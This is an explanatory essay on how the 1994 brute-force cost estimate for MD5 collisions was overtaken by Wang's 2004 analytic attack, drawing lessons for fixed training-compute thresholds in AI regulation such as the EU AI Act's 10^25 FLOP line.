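# The MD5 brute-force estimate and fixed compute thresholds in AI regulation

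## What an attack-cost estimate and a compute threshold each measure

MD5 is a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string of bits that serves as the file's fingerprint. Rivest (1992), in *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, intended it for digital signatures, and the software industry relied on it for many years. In 1994 two cryptographers estimated that a $10 million machine could defeat MD5 by brute force in about 24 days. Brute force here means hashing one input after another until two of them give the same result. Volunteers started such a search in 2004, but less than six months later a team of researchers announced a mathematical attack that needed millions of times less work.

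Governments now write similar numbers into AI law. They decide whether to regulate a model by comparing the computation used to train it with a fixed figure. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Can better methods make a number fixed in law outdated, as happened with the MD5 estimate?

The MD5 estimate stood for ten years. A search based on it began in 2004, and a mathematical attack overtook that search within months. People often say, wrongly, that the estimate itself fell within months. Ten years is a long time by the standards of AI law, which has had compute thresholds only since 2023.

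### Hash functions, collisions and preimages

Digital signature schemes work on short inputs, so a person who wants to sign a long contract first hashes it and then signs the hash. The recipient hashes the contract again and checks the signature against the result. Stevens explains in *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks* that if two files share a hash, a signature on one is also valid on the other. A fraudster who has a harmless file and a harmful file with the same hash can get a signature on the harmless one and attach it to the harmful one.

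A collision is a pair of different inputs that produce the same output. Every hash function has collisions. MD5, for example, has 2^128 possible outputs and vastly more possible inputs, so some inputs must share an output. The only question is how much work it takes to find a collision.

Finding a preimage, an input that produces a given output, is much harder than finding a collision, where the attacker has no fixed target and can choose both inputs freely. Finding a second preimage, where the attacker already knows one input with the given output and must find another, usually takes about as much work as finding a preimage. Signatures need protection against both collisions and second preimages, so *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012) rates a hash function used for signatures by its collision resistance, which is weaker than its second-preimage resistance.

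Finding MD5 collisions now takes little computation, but Stevens reports no effective preimage attack on MD5. An attacker still cannot produce a file that matches the MD5 hash of somebody else's file, and has to prepare both colliding files together.

### The birthday bound

A hash function with n-bit outputs has N = 2^n possible outputs. If the outputs behave like random draws, each trial has a one in N chance of finding a preimage, so an attacker should expect to need on the order of N trials.

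The calculation for a collision is different because each new output can match any earlier one. After k trials the attacker has k outputs, which form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly k²/2. Each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the expected number of matches is about k²/(2N). This reaches one when k² = 2N, or when k is about 1.4 times the square root of N. Since N = 2^n, a collision takes about 2^(n/2) trials, up to a small constant factor.

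Cryptographers call this the birthday bound, after a familiar puzzle about shared birthdays. Mironov (2005), in *Hash functions*, notes that 23 people form 253 pairs, each with a one in 365 chance of sharing a birthday, and that the probability of at least one match is almost 51%. Finding someone who shares your own birthday, which corresponds to the preimage problem, takes far more people. A more careful calculation changes only the constant in the bound. The chance of a collision passes one half at about 1.2 × 2^(n/2) trials, and the average number needed is about 1.25 × 2^(n/2).

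For example, a toy function with 16-bit outputs has 65,536 possible outputs, and 2^(16/2) is 256. With the constant included, an attacker needs about 320 trials on average to find two inputs with the same output. After 300 trials, the attacker has 44,850 pairs and a roughly even chance that at least one of them matches. Hitting one chosen output would take about 65,000 trials.

Adding one to the exponent doubles the work, and adding ten multiplies it by about a thousand. The table leaves out the constants and assumes a single computer that tries a million inputs per second.

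| Output length | Trials for a collision | Time | Trials for a preimage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2^8 | 0.0003 seconds | 2^16 | 0.07 seconds |
| 32 bits | 2^16 | 0.07 seconds | 2^32 | 72 minutes |
| 64 bits | 2^32 | 72 minutes | 2^64 | 585,000 years |
| 128 bits | 2^64 | 585,000 years | 2^128 | about 10^25 years |

MD5 belongs in the last row. In 1992 Rivest conjectured the same two figures for it, on the order of 2^64 operations to find a collision and 2^128 to find a preimage. A collision search could take far less than 585,000 years, because an attacker can divide it among many machines. Whether 2^64 operations are feasible then depends on how much the attacker can spend, and the 1994 estimate gives a price for the search.

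### Generic and analytic attacks

A birthday search works on any hash function with a 128-bit output. Mironov calls this kind of attack generic, and it is commonly known as brute force. It treats the function as a black box, so careful design cannot prevent it, though a longer output can make it impractical. An analytic attack exploits the internal structure of a particular design to find a collision with less work than a generic attack needs. Cryptographers consider a hash function broken once someone shows that such an attack exists, even if the function is still good enough for some uses.

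The 1994 figure followed from the size of the hash and the time needed to compute one. Hal (1994), who described the result on the cypherpunks mailing list that August, noted that it did not depend on MD5's internal design.

An attack-cost estimate measures the computation needed by the best method known at the time, so it is an upper limit on the true minimum. Finding an MD5 collision never requires more computation than the birthday search, which is always available, but someone may find a method that requires less.

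The true minimum amount of computation needed to produce a collision is tiny. Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that, because collisions exist, a short, fast program that prints one must also exist, even if nobody knows which program that is. "Collision resistant" therefore means that people know of no efficient method for finding collisions, not that none exists. An attack-cost estimate partly measures human knowledge, so it should include the date it was made.

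In *Key Lengths*, Lenstra distinguishes two ways the cost of an attack can fall. One is that computers get cheaper, which lowers the price of the same attack on every system. Lenstra assumes that this price halves every 18 months. DES, an older US encryption standard with 56-bit keys, illustrates the effect. Lenstra measures cost in dollardays, the price of the equipment multiplied by the number of days it has to run. A 1980 design for trying every DES key would have cost about 100 million dollardays, and a 1993 design about 150,000. Both designs used exhaustive search, and the cost fell because hardware had improved.

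The other way is for somebody to find a better attack. That usually weakens only one type of system, and Lenstra sees no mechanism that controls how fast such discoveries come. A designer can allow for cheaper computers by adding a bit of security every 18 months, but can only guess how much to add for an unknown attack. Giry and Bulens (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, date Lenstra's chapter to June 2004, two months before the MD5 collisions appeared. The chapter already described MD5 as widely suspected of falling short of its nominal 2^64, but did not estimate the shortfall.

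### FLOP, training compute, thresholds and algorithmic progress

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of arithmetic, whereas FLOP per second, which many people confusingly write as FLOPS, measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI processor that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. That comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week.

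Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model, that is, to adjust the model's numerical parameters by exposing it to data. Heim and Koessler found no standard way to measure training compute. They would count only the main training run, while a recital of the EU's AI Act also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties on the developer. Under the AI Act, for instance, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (*Beyond Training*, 2026). Lawmakers like the measure because developers can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts. But training compute is only indirectly related to harm, which is what lawmakers care about. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates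 with a model's loss (its error on the training task), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They conclude that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, with hardware held constant. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also counts better data and training techniques. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed tenfold. A model that used to take 10^26 FLOP now takes 10^25, and a developer who still uses 10^26 gets a model that would once have taken 10^27. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress in both ways, as less compute for the same capability and as more capability for the same compute.

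### How each number can go out of date

A compute threshold is a rule, so it can't be refuted the way a claim that MD5 collisions require 2^64 operations can, but the judgement behind it, that models below the line rarely need attention, can go out of date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the price of computation from the efficiency of the algorithms, as Lenstra does. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold and the law begins to burden smaller firms, while better algorithms let models that lawmakers meant to catch stay under it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators must lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

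Sources disagree about how soon this happens. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that innovation would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and that regulators should therefore have the power to revise thresholds quickly. Heim and Koessler accept that the link between compute and risk will weaken but expect it to do so gradually, which would leave time for revision. MD5 gives a reason not to count on gradual change. By Stevens's figures, the number of operations needed for the best known collision attack fell from 2^64 to 2^40 in 2004, a factor of nearly 17 million in a single step.

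## The brute-force estimate for MD5 and the early warnings, 1992 to 1996

When Rivest published MD5 in April 1992, he conjectured that finding a collision would take on the order of 2^64 operations. Since 2^64 is the birthday bound for MD5, he was in effect conjecturing that no collision attack is faster than brute force. Nobody could have proved this at the time. Kaliski and Robshaw (1993) wrote in *On "Pseudocollisions" in the MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* that no hash function had yet been proved secure.

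Rivest had reasons to be careful. MD5 replaced his own MD4, a very fast 1990 design that he felt people were adopting more quickly than the existing reviews justified. He described MD4 as "at the edge" of what might survive cryptanalysis. He made MD5 slightly slower to widen the margin of safety, mainly by adding a fourth round of mixing and changing details of the other three. He reported that MD5 had withstood careful scrutiny, but he also called it a relatively new algorithm for which further security analysis was justified.

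### The $10 million machine

No single computer of the time could perform 2^64 operations, so a practical attack depended on dividing them efficiently among many. With the methods known before 1994, m processors found a collision only about √m times faster than one, so 100 processors were ten times faster.

The loss occurs because the machine compares fewer pairs when its processors work separately. If each of m processors computes k outputs and compares only its own outputs with one another, the machine covers about m × k²/2 pairs. If the processors pool all mk outputs, the machine covers about m² × k²/2 pairs, which is m times as many.

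*Parallel Collision Search with Cryptanalytic Applications* (van Oorschot and Wiener, 1996) describes a practical way to pool the outputs and gain the full factor of m. Van Oorschot and Wiener, who worked at Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian telecommunications laboratory, first presented the method in August 1994. Storing every output was impractical, since some 3 × 10^19 outputs of 16 bytes each would fill about 500 million terabytes. Instead, each processor follows a trail, hashing a value, then hashing the result, and so on. In the 1994 version, it reports a value to the central memory only if the value starts with 36 zero bits, which happens about once in 69 billion steps. Two trails that reach the same value are identical from there on, so they lead to the same report. When a report repeats, the machine retraces the two trails to find where they met.

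The average number of steps is a little higher than the birthday bound. A plain birthday search takes about 1.25 × 2^64 steps, but a forger needs a harmless document and a harmful one with the same hash. Half of all collisions are between two versions of the same document, so the forger needs two collisions on average to get a useful one. The number of collisions grows with the square of the number of steps, so finding two takes √2 times as many steps as finding one, or √π × 2^64 (about 3.3 × 10^19) in total.

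Van Oorschot and Wiener based the machine's price on an internal study of a chip designed only to search for MD5 collisions. The chip would perform 50 million steps a second and cost $15, plus $7 for its share of the surrounding equipment. The 1994 version budgeted $2.25 million for 30 gigabytes of memory and the remaining $7.75 million for about 350,000 chips. Each chip would work on 64 trails at once, so a single trail would advance by 781,250 steps a second.

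| Stage | Calculation | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Search until a useful collision occurs | 3.27 × 10^19 steps ÷ (350,000 chips × 50 million steps a second) | 21.6 days |
| Detect the collision | 2^36 steps ÷ 781,250 steps a second | 1.0 day |
| Locate the collision | 1.5 × 2^36 steps ÷ 781,250 steps a second | 1.5 days |
| Total | | about 24 days |

Buying more chips shortens the search for a collision, but detecting and locating it still takes two and a half days because each step of a trail depends on the previous one.

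With the older square-root gain, the same 350,000 chips would have needed about 280 years. The 1994 estimate therefore owed as much to a better brute-force method as to cheap hardware. Van Oorschot and Wiener concluded that 128-bit outputs would be too short for some applications in the future, and perhaps already were. DES was much easier to break. By their figures, a $10 million machine would find a DES key in about 21 minutes. Hal, who heard the MD5 result at the Crypto conference, doubted that it was "anything to really worry about" but thought it might point to the need for a longer hash within a few years.

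The later journal version cut the time to 21 days for the same $10 million. It used the same chip but assumed that memory cost $50 a megabyte instead of $75, and it calculated the best split of the budget numerically. The revised machine had 420,000 chips and only 18 gigabytes of memory. The paper also estimated that the same attack on SHA-1, a US government standard with a 160-bit output, would take 2^16 times longer, or about 3,800 years. According to the paper, custom hardware was far more effective for most attacks than spare time on computers connected to the internet.

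All these figures rest on the assumption that MD5 behaves like a random function. Since the calculation did not account for MD5's internal design, it could not reveal a flaw there that would make collisions far easier to find.

### Partial attacks on MD5

By 1994 there was already evidence that MD5 was less random than it looked. MD5 handles a message in 512-bit blocks and keeps a 128-bit running state, which starts at a value fixed in the specification. A compression function mixes each block into the state, and the state after the last block is the hash. The cryptographers Merkle and Damgård showed that if nobody can find collisions in the compression function of such a design, nobody can find them in the whole hash function either.

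Den Boer and Bosselaers (1994), in *Collisions for the compression function of MD5*, showed that MD5 could not rely on this theorem. In work they presented in 1993, they ran the compression function on the same message block from two slightly different starting states and got the same output. Their program took about four minutes on average to find such a collision on a PC with a 33 MHz processor. They also thought that two of the six changes Rivest had made to MD4, both intended as extra protection, were poorly considered. One of these two changes made their collisions possible.

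Kaliski and Robshaw, who worked at RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company behind MD5, replied in a note dated 23 April 1993. They called the result a pseudocollision and argued that it had no evident practical consequences. A forger needs two different messages with the same hash, but den Boer and Bosselaers had used the same block twice and changed four bits of the starting state. In normal use, every MD5 hash begins from the same fixed state. Kaliski and Robshaw saw no way to extend the method to real collisions and concluded that it was reasonable to believe MD5 remained secure.

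A result that was harder to dismiss came in May 1996, when Hans Dobbertin of the German Information Security Agency announced a collision in MD5's compression function. He had spent 1995 attacking MD5's relatives and had broken MD4 completely. In the new collision, two different blocks produced the same output from the same starting state. Dobbertin (1996), in *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack*, put the work at about 10 hours on a Pentium PC. This fell short of a collision in MD5 itself only because the starting state came from his calculation and not from the MD5 specification. Dobbertin described such pairs as collisions with a "wrong initial value".

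| Result | Starting state | Message blocks | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocollision, 1993 | Two states that differ in four bits | Identical | About 4 minutes on a 33 MHz PC |
| Compression-function collision, 1996 | One state, which the attacker cannot set in advance | Different | About 10 hours on a Pentium PC |
| Collision in MD5 itself | The fixed state in the specification | Different | About 2^64 operations by the best method known in 1996 |

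Dobbertin expected that closing the gap would take hard additional work but could be done. He wrote that his attack did not yet threaten practical uses of MD5 but came rather close, and that it would be "unwise to assume that the attack could not be improved". Borrowing Rivest's old phrase about MD4, he said that MD5 now stood at the edge.

Dobbertin advised people to stop building MD5 into signature schemes and anything else that needs collision resistance. He recommended SHA-1 or RIPEMD-160, the latter of which he had helped design. Both have 160-bit outputs, so switching would also have protected against the $10 million machine, which Dobbertin mentioned as a reason why 128 bits might become too short sooner than expected. He thought MD5 could still be used where security depends only on the difficulty of finding a preimage.

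In November 1996 RSA Laboratories gave its customers similar advice. In *On Recent Results for MD2, MD4 and MD5*, Robshaw (1996) was much less confident about MD5 than he had been in 1993. Attack techniques had been extended from MD4 to MD5 surprisingly quickly, and he thought it prudent to expect full collisions soon. He recommended against using MD5 in new applications that need collision resistance.

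### Why MD5 stayed in use

MD5 remained in wide use despite these warnings. In February 1997, *HMAC* (Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti, 1997) still listed it with SHA-1 as one of the two most widely used cryptographic hash functions. One reason is that many applications did not depend on collision resistance. The HMAC method, for example, lets two parties who share a secret key check that nobody has altered their messages. An outsider without the key cannot compute trial hashes in private, so a collision attack would require collecting about 2^64 messages that the two parties had authenticated with the same key. Krawczyk and colleagues estimated that this would take 250,000 years on a link carrying a billion bits a second. They contrasted this with ordinary collision search, which needs no key and which they described as "approaching feasibility".

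Some engineers adopted MD5 even though they knew of the warnings. Metzger and Simpson's internet standard, *IP Authentication using Keyed MD5* (1995), required every implementation of a security feature for internet traffic to support MD5 with a secret key. They cited the 1993 collisions and the $10 million machine, and acknowledged that technology was catching up with 128-bit hashes. But they thought it unclear whether the machine's attack would work against keyed MD5, and suggested longer hashes only for applications that needed extremely high security. Another MD5 standard, for authenticating messages between internet routers, followed in January 1997, according to ICIR's *Information on MD5*.

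Speed also favoured MD5. Metzger and Simpson asked for suggestions of faster algorithms, because MD5 was reportedly too slow for the newest network links. The replacements that Dobbertin and Robshaw recommended were slower. Krawczyk and colleagues thought SHA-1 was stronger, but allowed MD5 within HMAC where its speed was critical. Robshaw likewise accepted that performance, or products that customers already had, might make a move to SHA-1 undesirable. In those cases he asked customers to confirm that they did not need collision resistance or that the known attacks did not apply to them.

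Robshaw set no deadline for products that did need collision resistance. He wrote that they should move away from MD5 "when practical and convenient", probably as part of the vendor's normal release cycle. He considered existing signatures safe because forging one requires a second preimage, which the new techniques did not help find. This is a good argument about old signatures, but it barely applies to a product that keeps signing new documents, where a forger needs only a collision. Robshaw expected collisions to be found soon.

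Users outside the field found the 1996 result difficult to judge. Visser (1996), in *MD5 collisions*, confirmed Dobbertin's example on a home copy of the software and told an internet discussion group that new versions of PGP, a program for encrypting and signing email, should drop MD5. One participant noticed that PGP's file format already had room for a different hash function. Others preferred to wait. One objected that two inputs differing in a single bit could hardly matter for a signed message, and another participant replied that a single bit can change the sum in a promise to pay. Part of the difficulty was that Dobbertin's original announcement was only two pages long. In November 1997, Back (1997), in *Re: Dobbertin & md5*, still complained that the announcement explained neither how Dobbertin had built the collision nor how many starting states the method covered. A discussion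 among enthusiasts is weak evidence of what software companies thought, but it shows that technically minded people drew opposite conclusions from the same result.

Nobody could say when the last step would come, either. At the rate Lenstra assumes, cheaper hardware would cut the price of the $10 million machine to about $100,000 by 2004, but an analytic attack could come at any time. Dobbertin gave no date for the improvement he anticipated, and Robshaw wrote that nobody could tell how much time or effort it would take. Krawczyk and colleagues wrote that if someone found MD5 collisions after, say, 2^30 messages, users would have to replace MD5 immediately, and the damage would be far worse for digital signatures than for HMAC.

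## The volunteer search and the published collision, 2004

At the start of 2004, eight years after Dobbertin's warning, nobody had yet shown two inputs with the same MD5 hash. Jean-Luc Cooke and his company, CertainKey Cryptosystems, set out to find a pair by brute force, dividing the work among volunteers' computers. They registered the project as MD5CRK in January (SourceForge's *md5crk* (2004) gives the date as the 22nd), and it went live on 1 March.

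### MD5CRK

The project was meant more to persuade people than to discover anything. According to its website, which Boing Boing (2004) quoted that week, it aimed to raise awareness of MD5's weaknesses and of how much software relied on MD5, including digital signatures and SSL, the protocol that protected web connections. CertainKey also offered 10,000 Canadian dollars for a collision.

One supporter compared MD5CRK with the public searches that had broken DES in the late 1990s. Perry Metzger, who had co-written the 1995 standard for keyed MD5, rejected the comparison. In *Re: NetBSD MD5CRK team*, Metzger (2004) asked why the search was a valuable use of processors and electricity. He argued that breaking DES had been worthwhile because many people claimed it could not be done. He had a point, since a brute-force collision would only have confirmed the birthday bound. But vendors had been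 putting off the move from MD5 since 1996, and a real collision might have been harder for them to ignore than a calculation.

Volunteers could run a standalone program or visit a website that carried MD5CRK's applet, a small program that ran inside the web page. The applet was controversial because visitors could contribute processor time without noticing, although it had a button to turn it off.

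The search used the trails that van Oorschot and Wiener described in 1994. Volunteers' computers reported only values that began with 32 zero bits, which occur about once in 4.3 billion hashes. According to distributedcomputing.info's *Recently Completed Distributed Computing Projects*, the organisers expected to need about 5 billion of these reported values, or points. The project had collected just over 10 million when it stopped. The other figures in the table follow from these two counts and the project's 170 days of work.

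| | Expected to be enough | Reached by August 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 5 billion | 10 million |
| Hashes | 2.1 × 10^19 | 4.3 × 10^16 |
| Time at the project's average speed | about 230 years | 170 days |
| Chance of having found a collision | about 1 in 2 | about 1 in 370,000 |

The volunteers did 0.2% of the work, but their chance of success was far smaller than 0.2%, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of hashes. If their machines had doubled in speed every 18 months, in line with Lenstra's assumption about prices, the search would have taken about ten years.

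A much lower estimate of the workload still circulates, but it is too low by a factor of hundreds. It gives three weeks on System X, a Virginia Tech supercomputer with a peak speed of about 12 teraflops (12 trillion FLOP per second), or on about 6,000 ordinary processors. The estimate divides the average number of hashes, 2.3 × 10^19, by the machine's operations per second, as if one hash took one operation. MD5 puts even a short input through 64 steps, each of which takes several operations.

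The project's own results also contradict the estimate. MD5CRK had 1,803 participants. If 6,000 processors could have finished in three weeks, 1,803 processors running full time would have needed about ten weeks. Many volunteers surely ran the program only part of the time, but that cannot explain why they had done only 0.2% of the work after 24 weeks. On average they computed about 3 billion hashes a second, roughly one six-thousandth of what the $10 million machine of 1994 would have computed. CommerceNet (2004) wrote that August that brute force was "just becoming possible", which was fair for somebody who could afford custom chips but not for MD5CRK.

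### The announcement at Crypto 2004

The news came in the week of the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara, California. On 12 August the French cryptographer Antoine Joux and three colleagues announced a collision in SHA-0, the withdrawn predecessor of SHA-1. Financial Cryptography's *SHA0 is cracked* (2004) reproduces their message, in which they estimate the work at about 2^51 operations and 80,000 processor hours. Brute force on SHA-0's 160-bit output would have taken about 2^80 operations.

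Four days later a team from China posted *Collisions for Hash Functions MD4, MD5, HAVAL-128 and RIPEMD* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2004), a short paper with collisions for all four functions. For MD5, it listed pairs of 1,024-bit messages, with almost no explanation of how the team had found them. Readers who tested the first version found that the messages did not collide. In *A collision in MD5'*, Rescorla (2004) traced the failure to byte order. The MD5 specification lists the bytes of the starting state in the reverse of the usual order, and the team had read them in the wrong order. The messages did collide from that mistaken starting state, so the team had broken a near-copy of MD5, which Rescorla called MD5'.

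Dobbertin's 1996 collision had also used the wrong starting state, but Wang's team could choose any starting state and he could not. Rose, a Qualcomm engineer who attended the conference, reports in *MD5 collisions?* (2004) that the team learned of the mistake there, contacted colleagues in China, and had two new collisions by the next day. The corrected paper is dated 17 August. The quick correction was more convincing evidence for the method than a correct first version would have been, and Rose thought nobody could now doubt that the team could find collisions at will.

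Xiaoyun Wang of Shandong University presented the results that evening at the rump session, where researchers give short, informal talks on new work. McCullagh (2004), in *Crypto researchers abuzz over flaws*, reported that strong interest led the organisers to arrange the first webcast in the conference's 24-year history. At least some of the audience gave Wang a standing ovation. CITP Blog's *Report from Crypto 2004* (2004) called MD5 "fatally wounded" and predicted that its use would be phased out.

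Experts agreed that MD5 should be replaced, but not on how urgently. Jim Hughes, the conference's general chairman, told McCullagh that programmers should start moving away from MD5 before anyone turned the result into a useful attack. Schneier (2004), in *Cryptanalysis of MD5 and SHA*, found the week's results mathematically significant but no cause for alarm, though he called for a new hash standard. Swimmer and Poritz (2004), in *Hash Woes*, expected people to leave MD5 "as the opportunity arises", which is close to what RSA Laboratories had advised in 1996. One reason for the calm was that the colliding messages were blocks of random-looking data rather than, for example, two versions of a contract. Another was the amount of work needed to replace MD5. A summary in Slashdot's *Implications Of The Recent Hash Function Attacks* (2004) warned of catastrophic consequences for some kinds of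 signature, but also described updating the many older systems that relied on MD5 as "a massive undertaking".

MD5CRK had nothing left to demonstrate, so it published its database and closed on 24 August (distributedcomputing.info gives the 20th), less than six months after it began. In February 2005 Cooke, posting as jlcooke, announced in *CertainKey To Pay $10,000 For MD5 Collision* that the prize would go to Wang's team.

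### The cost of the attack

The August paper gave running times for MD5 but no count of operations. Each colliding message was two MD5 blocks long. On an IBM P690, a large multiprocessor server, the team needed about an hour to find a suitable pair of first blocks. They then needed between 15 seconds and 5 minutes to find each pair of second blocks that completed a collision.

Wang and Yu published the operation counts in 2005 in *How to Break MD5 and Other Hash Functions*. They estimated that the first block takes about 2^39 MD5 operations and the second about 2^32, which adds less than 1%, so the total is still about 2^39. Brute force takes about 2^64, so the attack cut the work by a factor of about 2^25, or about 33 million.

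Other published figures give slightly different factors. The average birthday search takes 1.25 × 2^64 operations, which raises the factor to about 42 million. Stevens rounds the attack up to 2^40, which lowers the factor to about 17 million. An article in *Science*, *Cryptologists Cook Up Some Hash for New 'Bake-Off'*, also put the attack at fewer than 2^40 steps. These differences hardly matter compared with the drop itself. A more important difference is that the 1994 machine was supposed to find a harmless and a harmful document with the same hash, while the 2004 attack produced two meaningless messages.

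If 2^39 operations took the P690 an hour, 2^64 would have taken it about 3,800 years. MD5CRK's volunteers, at their average speed, performed 2^39 hashes about every three minutes. They lacked the method used on the P690, which would have let them find a collision with far less computing power than they had.

The method was a form of differential cryptanalysis, the study of how a small difference between two inputs changes as a function processes them. A good hash function spreads any difference unpredictably, so the analyst looks for a difference that is unusually likely to cancel out by the end. Searching pairs with that difference then finds a collision much sooner than searching random inputs.

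### From the result to the method

Wang's team published the collisions almost seven months before they published the technique. Outsiders could check the result in seconds by hashing two messages, but they could not yet repeat it. Freedom to Tinker had called the first version of the paper odd because it did not explain where the collision came from, and Klima (2005) wrote in *Finding MD5 Collisions* that the team had kept the algorithm secret.

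Rose at first defended the team, arguing on 18 August that the paper already contained the method because its examples showed which differences between messages worked. An hour and a half later he withdrew part of this argument as too simple, since a search based only on those differences would be far less efficient than the team's. He expected a much more detailed paper, but said it would take time.

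Before the method was published, Rose and two colleagues, Hawkes and Paddon, worked backwards from the published examples to reconstruct the attack. They worked out much of it, but Hirshman (2007), in *Further Musings on the Wang et al. MD5 Collision*, found that the attack needed only about half the work they had stated and that one of the two cases they described did not work. In December 2004 Kaminsky, in *MD5 To Be Considered Harmful Someday*, used the colliding pair that Wang had released to build a demonstration attack on software, though he could not produce a new pair.

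Klima went further and developed a method that found a collision in eight hours on a notebook PC. He posted it on 8 March 2005. Financial Cryptography's *How to Break MD5 and Other Hash Functions* (2005) reported the release of Wang and Yu's draft on 13 March. Klima's method was much faster than theirs on the first block and slower on the second, so he concluded that the two probably differed. According to *Chosen Prefix Collisions for MD5 and Applications*, the path Wang and Yu described, which sets out how the difference should develop from step to step, was found by hand.

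Withholding the technique therefore gave MD5's users little protection. Once the examples were public, other cryptographers knew that an efficient attack existed and roughly what it looked like, and one of them developed his own within seven months. Before August 2004 they had known neither, and it had taken eight years to get from Dobbertin's result to a full collision.

### Wrong estimates and overtaken estimates

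The estimate of three weeks on a supercomputer was wrong about how much computation the search it described would take. The 1994 estimate remained correct for brute force. The day after Wang's talk, a $10 million machine would still have needed about 24 days to find an MD5 collision that way, but there was no longer any reason to build one because a better method existed. The 1994 estimate therefore no longer showed how safe MD5 was.

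Rivest's 1992 conjecture used the same number, 2^64, but was a stronger claim because it covered every method of attack. It was false when he published it, because the weakness was already in the design, but cryptographers took 12 years to show this. Wang's team disproved the conjecture but not the 1994 calculation. For a 128-bit hash function without known weaknesses, the calculation is still the best available estimate of what an attack would require.

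Mironov thought that software developers could reasonably treat MD5 as a black box until 2004, because it appeared to have withstood years of expert scrutiny. This is generous, given the 1996 warnings about MD5. Lenstra (2005), in *Further progress in hashing cryptanalysis*, counted MD5 among the functions already known to be weak. The drop was unsurprising except in its size and timing.

MD5 also remained resistant to preimage attacks. CommerceNet pointed out that none of the new attacks could find a preimage. Swimmer and Poritz were less reassured, because collisions in MD4 had been followed by partial preimage attacks, and they thought the same might happen to MD5. *Finding Preimages in Full MD5 Faster Than Exhaustive Search* later improved on brute force, but no practical preimage attack is known.

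Whether MD5 was still safe therefore depended on the application. Someone who checked a download against an honest publisher's hash was in little danger, because an attacker would have needed a second preimage. The certificates that websites use to prove their identity were harder to judge. In October 2004, Swimmer and Poritz thought these might be secure enough, because the authority that signs a certificate supplies part of its contents, which limits what a forger can prepare. By February 2005, Lenstra wanted MD5 removed from certificates unless someone had verified that such safeguards were in place.

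## Attack costs and the retirement of broken designs, 2005 to 2026

In the five years after the 2004 attack, cryptographers reduced the computation needed to find an MD5 collision by the same factor again, according to figures that Stevens collected. Other hash functions of the period resisted attack far better, so MD5 is a poor guide to how well such estimates usually hold up. The slow response to its failure was more typical. Companies kept signing with MD5 for years after they had good reason to stop, and much the same happened with its successor, SHA-1.

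### Three hash functions compared

The table gives the lowest published figure at each date for the computation needed to find a collision. The MD5 and SHA-1 columns follow Stevens. The last column covers SHA-256, a member of the SHA-2 family. The US standards agency NIST introduced that family in the early 2000s and now recommends it in place of SHA-1.

| Year | MD5 | SHA-1 | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
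| Before 2004 | 2^64 | 2^80 | 2^128 |
| 2004 | 2^40 (first actual collision) | 2^80 | 2^128 |
| 2005 | 2^37 | 2^69 | 2^128 |
| 2006 | 2^32 | 2^69 | 2^128 |
| 2007 | 2^25 | 2^69 | 2^128 |
| 2008 | 2^21 | 2^69 | 2^128 |
| 2009 | 2^16 | 2^69 | 2^128 |
| 2013 | 2^16 | 2^61 | 2^128 |
| 2017 | 2^16 | 2^61 (first actual collision) | 2^128 |

The number of operations needed to find an MD5 collision fell by a factor of 17 million in one step, then by the same factor again over five more steps, none larger than 128-fold. *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms* (Turner and Chen, 2011) cites a 2006 method by Klima that took about a minute instead of eight hours, and a 2007 method by Stevens that took ten seconds or less. The 2009 figure is 2^16, or 65,536 operations, which would take 0.07 seconds on a computer that performs a million a second. MD5, with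 its 128-bit output, now resists collisions only as well as a hash function with no weaknesses and a 32-bit output.

SHA-1 took longer to break than MD5, whose first published attack came with a working example. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues described an attack on SHA-1 that needed about 2,000 times less work than brute force. At 2^69 operations, it still required too much computation for anyone to try, and 12 years passed before a team produced an actual collision. That computation, on graphics processors, took about 2^63.1 operations, more than four times Stevens's own 2013 estimate.

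The SHA-1 column also leaves out several claims that did not hold up or that nobody could check. Stevens lists unpublished estimates of 2^63 in 2005 and 2^61 in 2007, and a 2009 estimate of 2^52 that its proposers withdrew. Anyone who relied on the 2009 claim would have thought that finding a SHA-1 collision took 1/512 of the computation needed by the best attack published since. Anyone who revises a number whenever somebody announces a better method risks making the same kind of error.

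Researchers have tried for more than 20 years, but nobody has published a collision attack on full SHA-256 that is faster than the birthday search. In 2024 a team produced a collision in a shortened version that runs 31 of the function's 64 steps, but such attacks become much harder with each added step.

### Why MD5 is a biased example

People cite MD5 because its security estimate collapsed, so it is a poor guide to how far an estimate is likely to fall. Between 2004 and 2013, the published estimate of the computation needed to find a collision fell by a factor of about 280 trillion for MD5 and about 500,000 for SHA-1, but did not fall for SHA-256.

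Rivest's collision estimate for MD5 failed completely, but his preimage estimate has held up almost unchanged, even though the same researchers studied both for the same number of years. The best preimage attack that Turner and Chen cite takes 2^123.4 operations, about 24 times fewer than Rivest's figure but still infeasible. They also found no practical weakness in HMAC-MD5, the keyed method for authenticating messages. The best attack they describe on it needs 2^97 queries, and it only distinguishes HMAC-MD5 from a similar construction built on a random function and does not forge messages.

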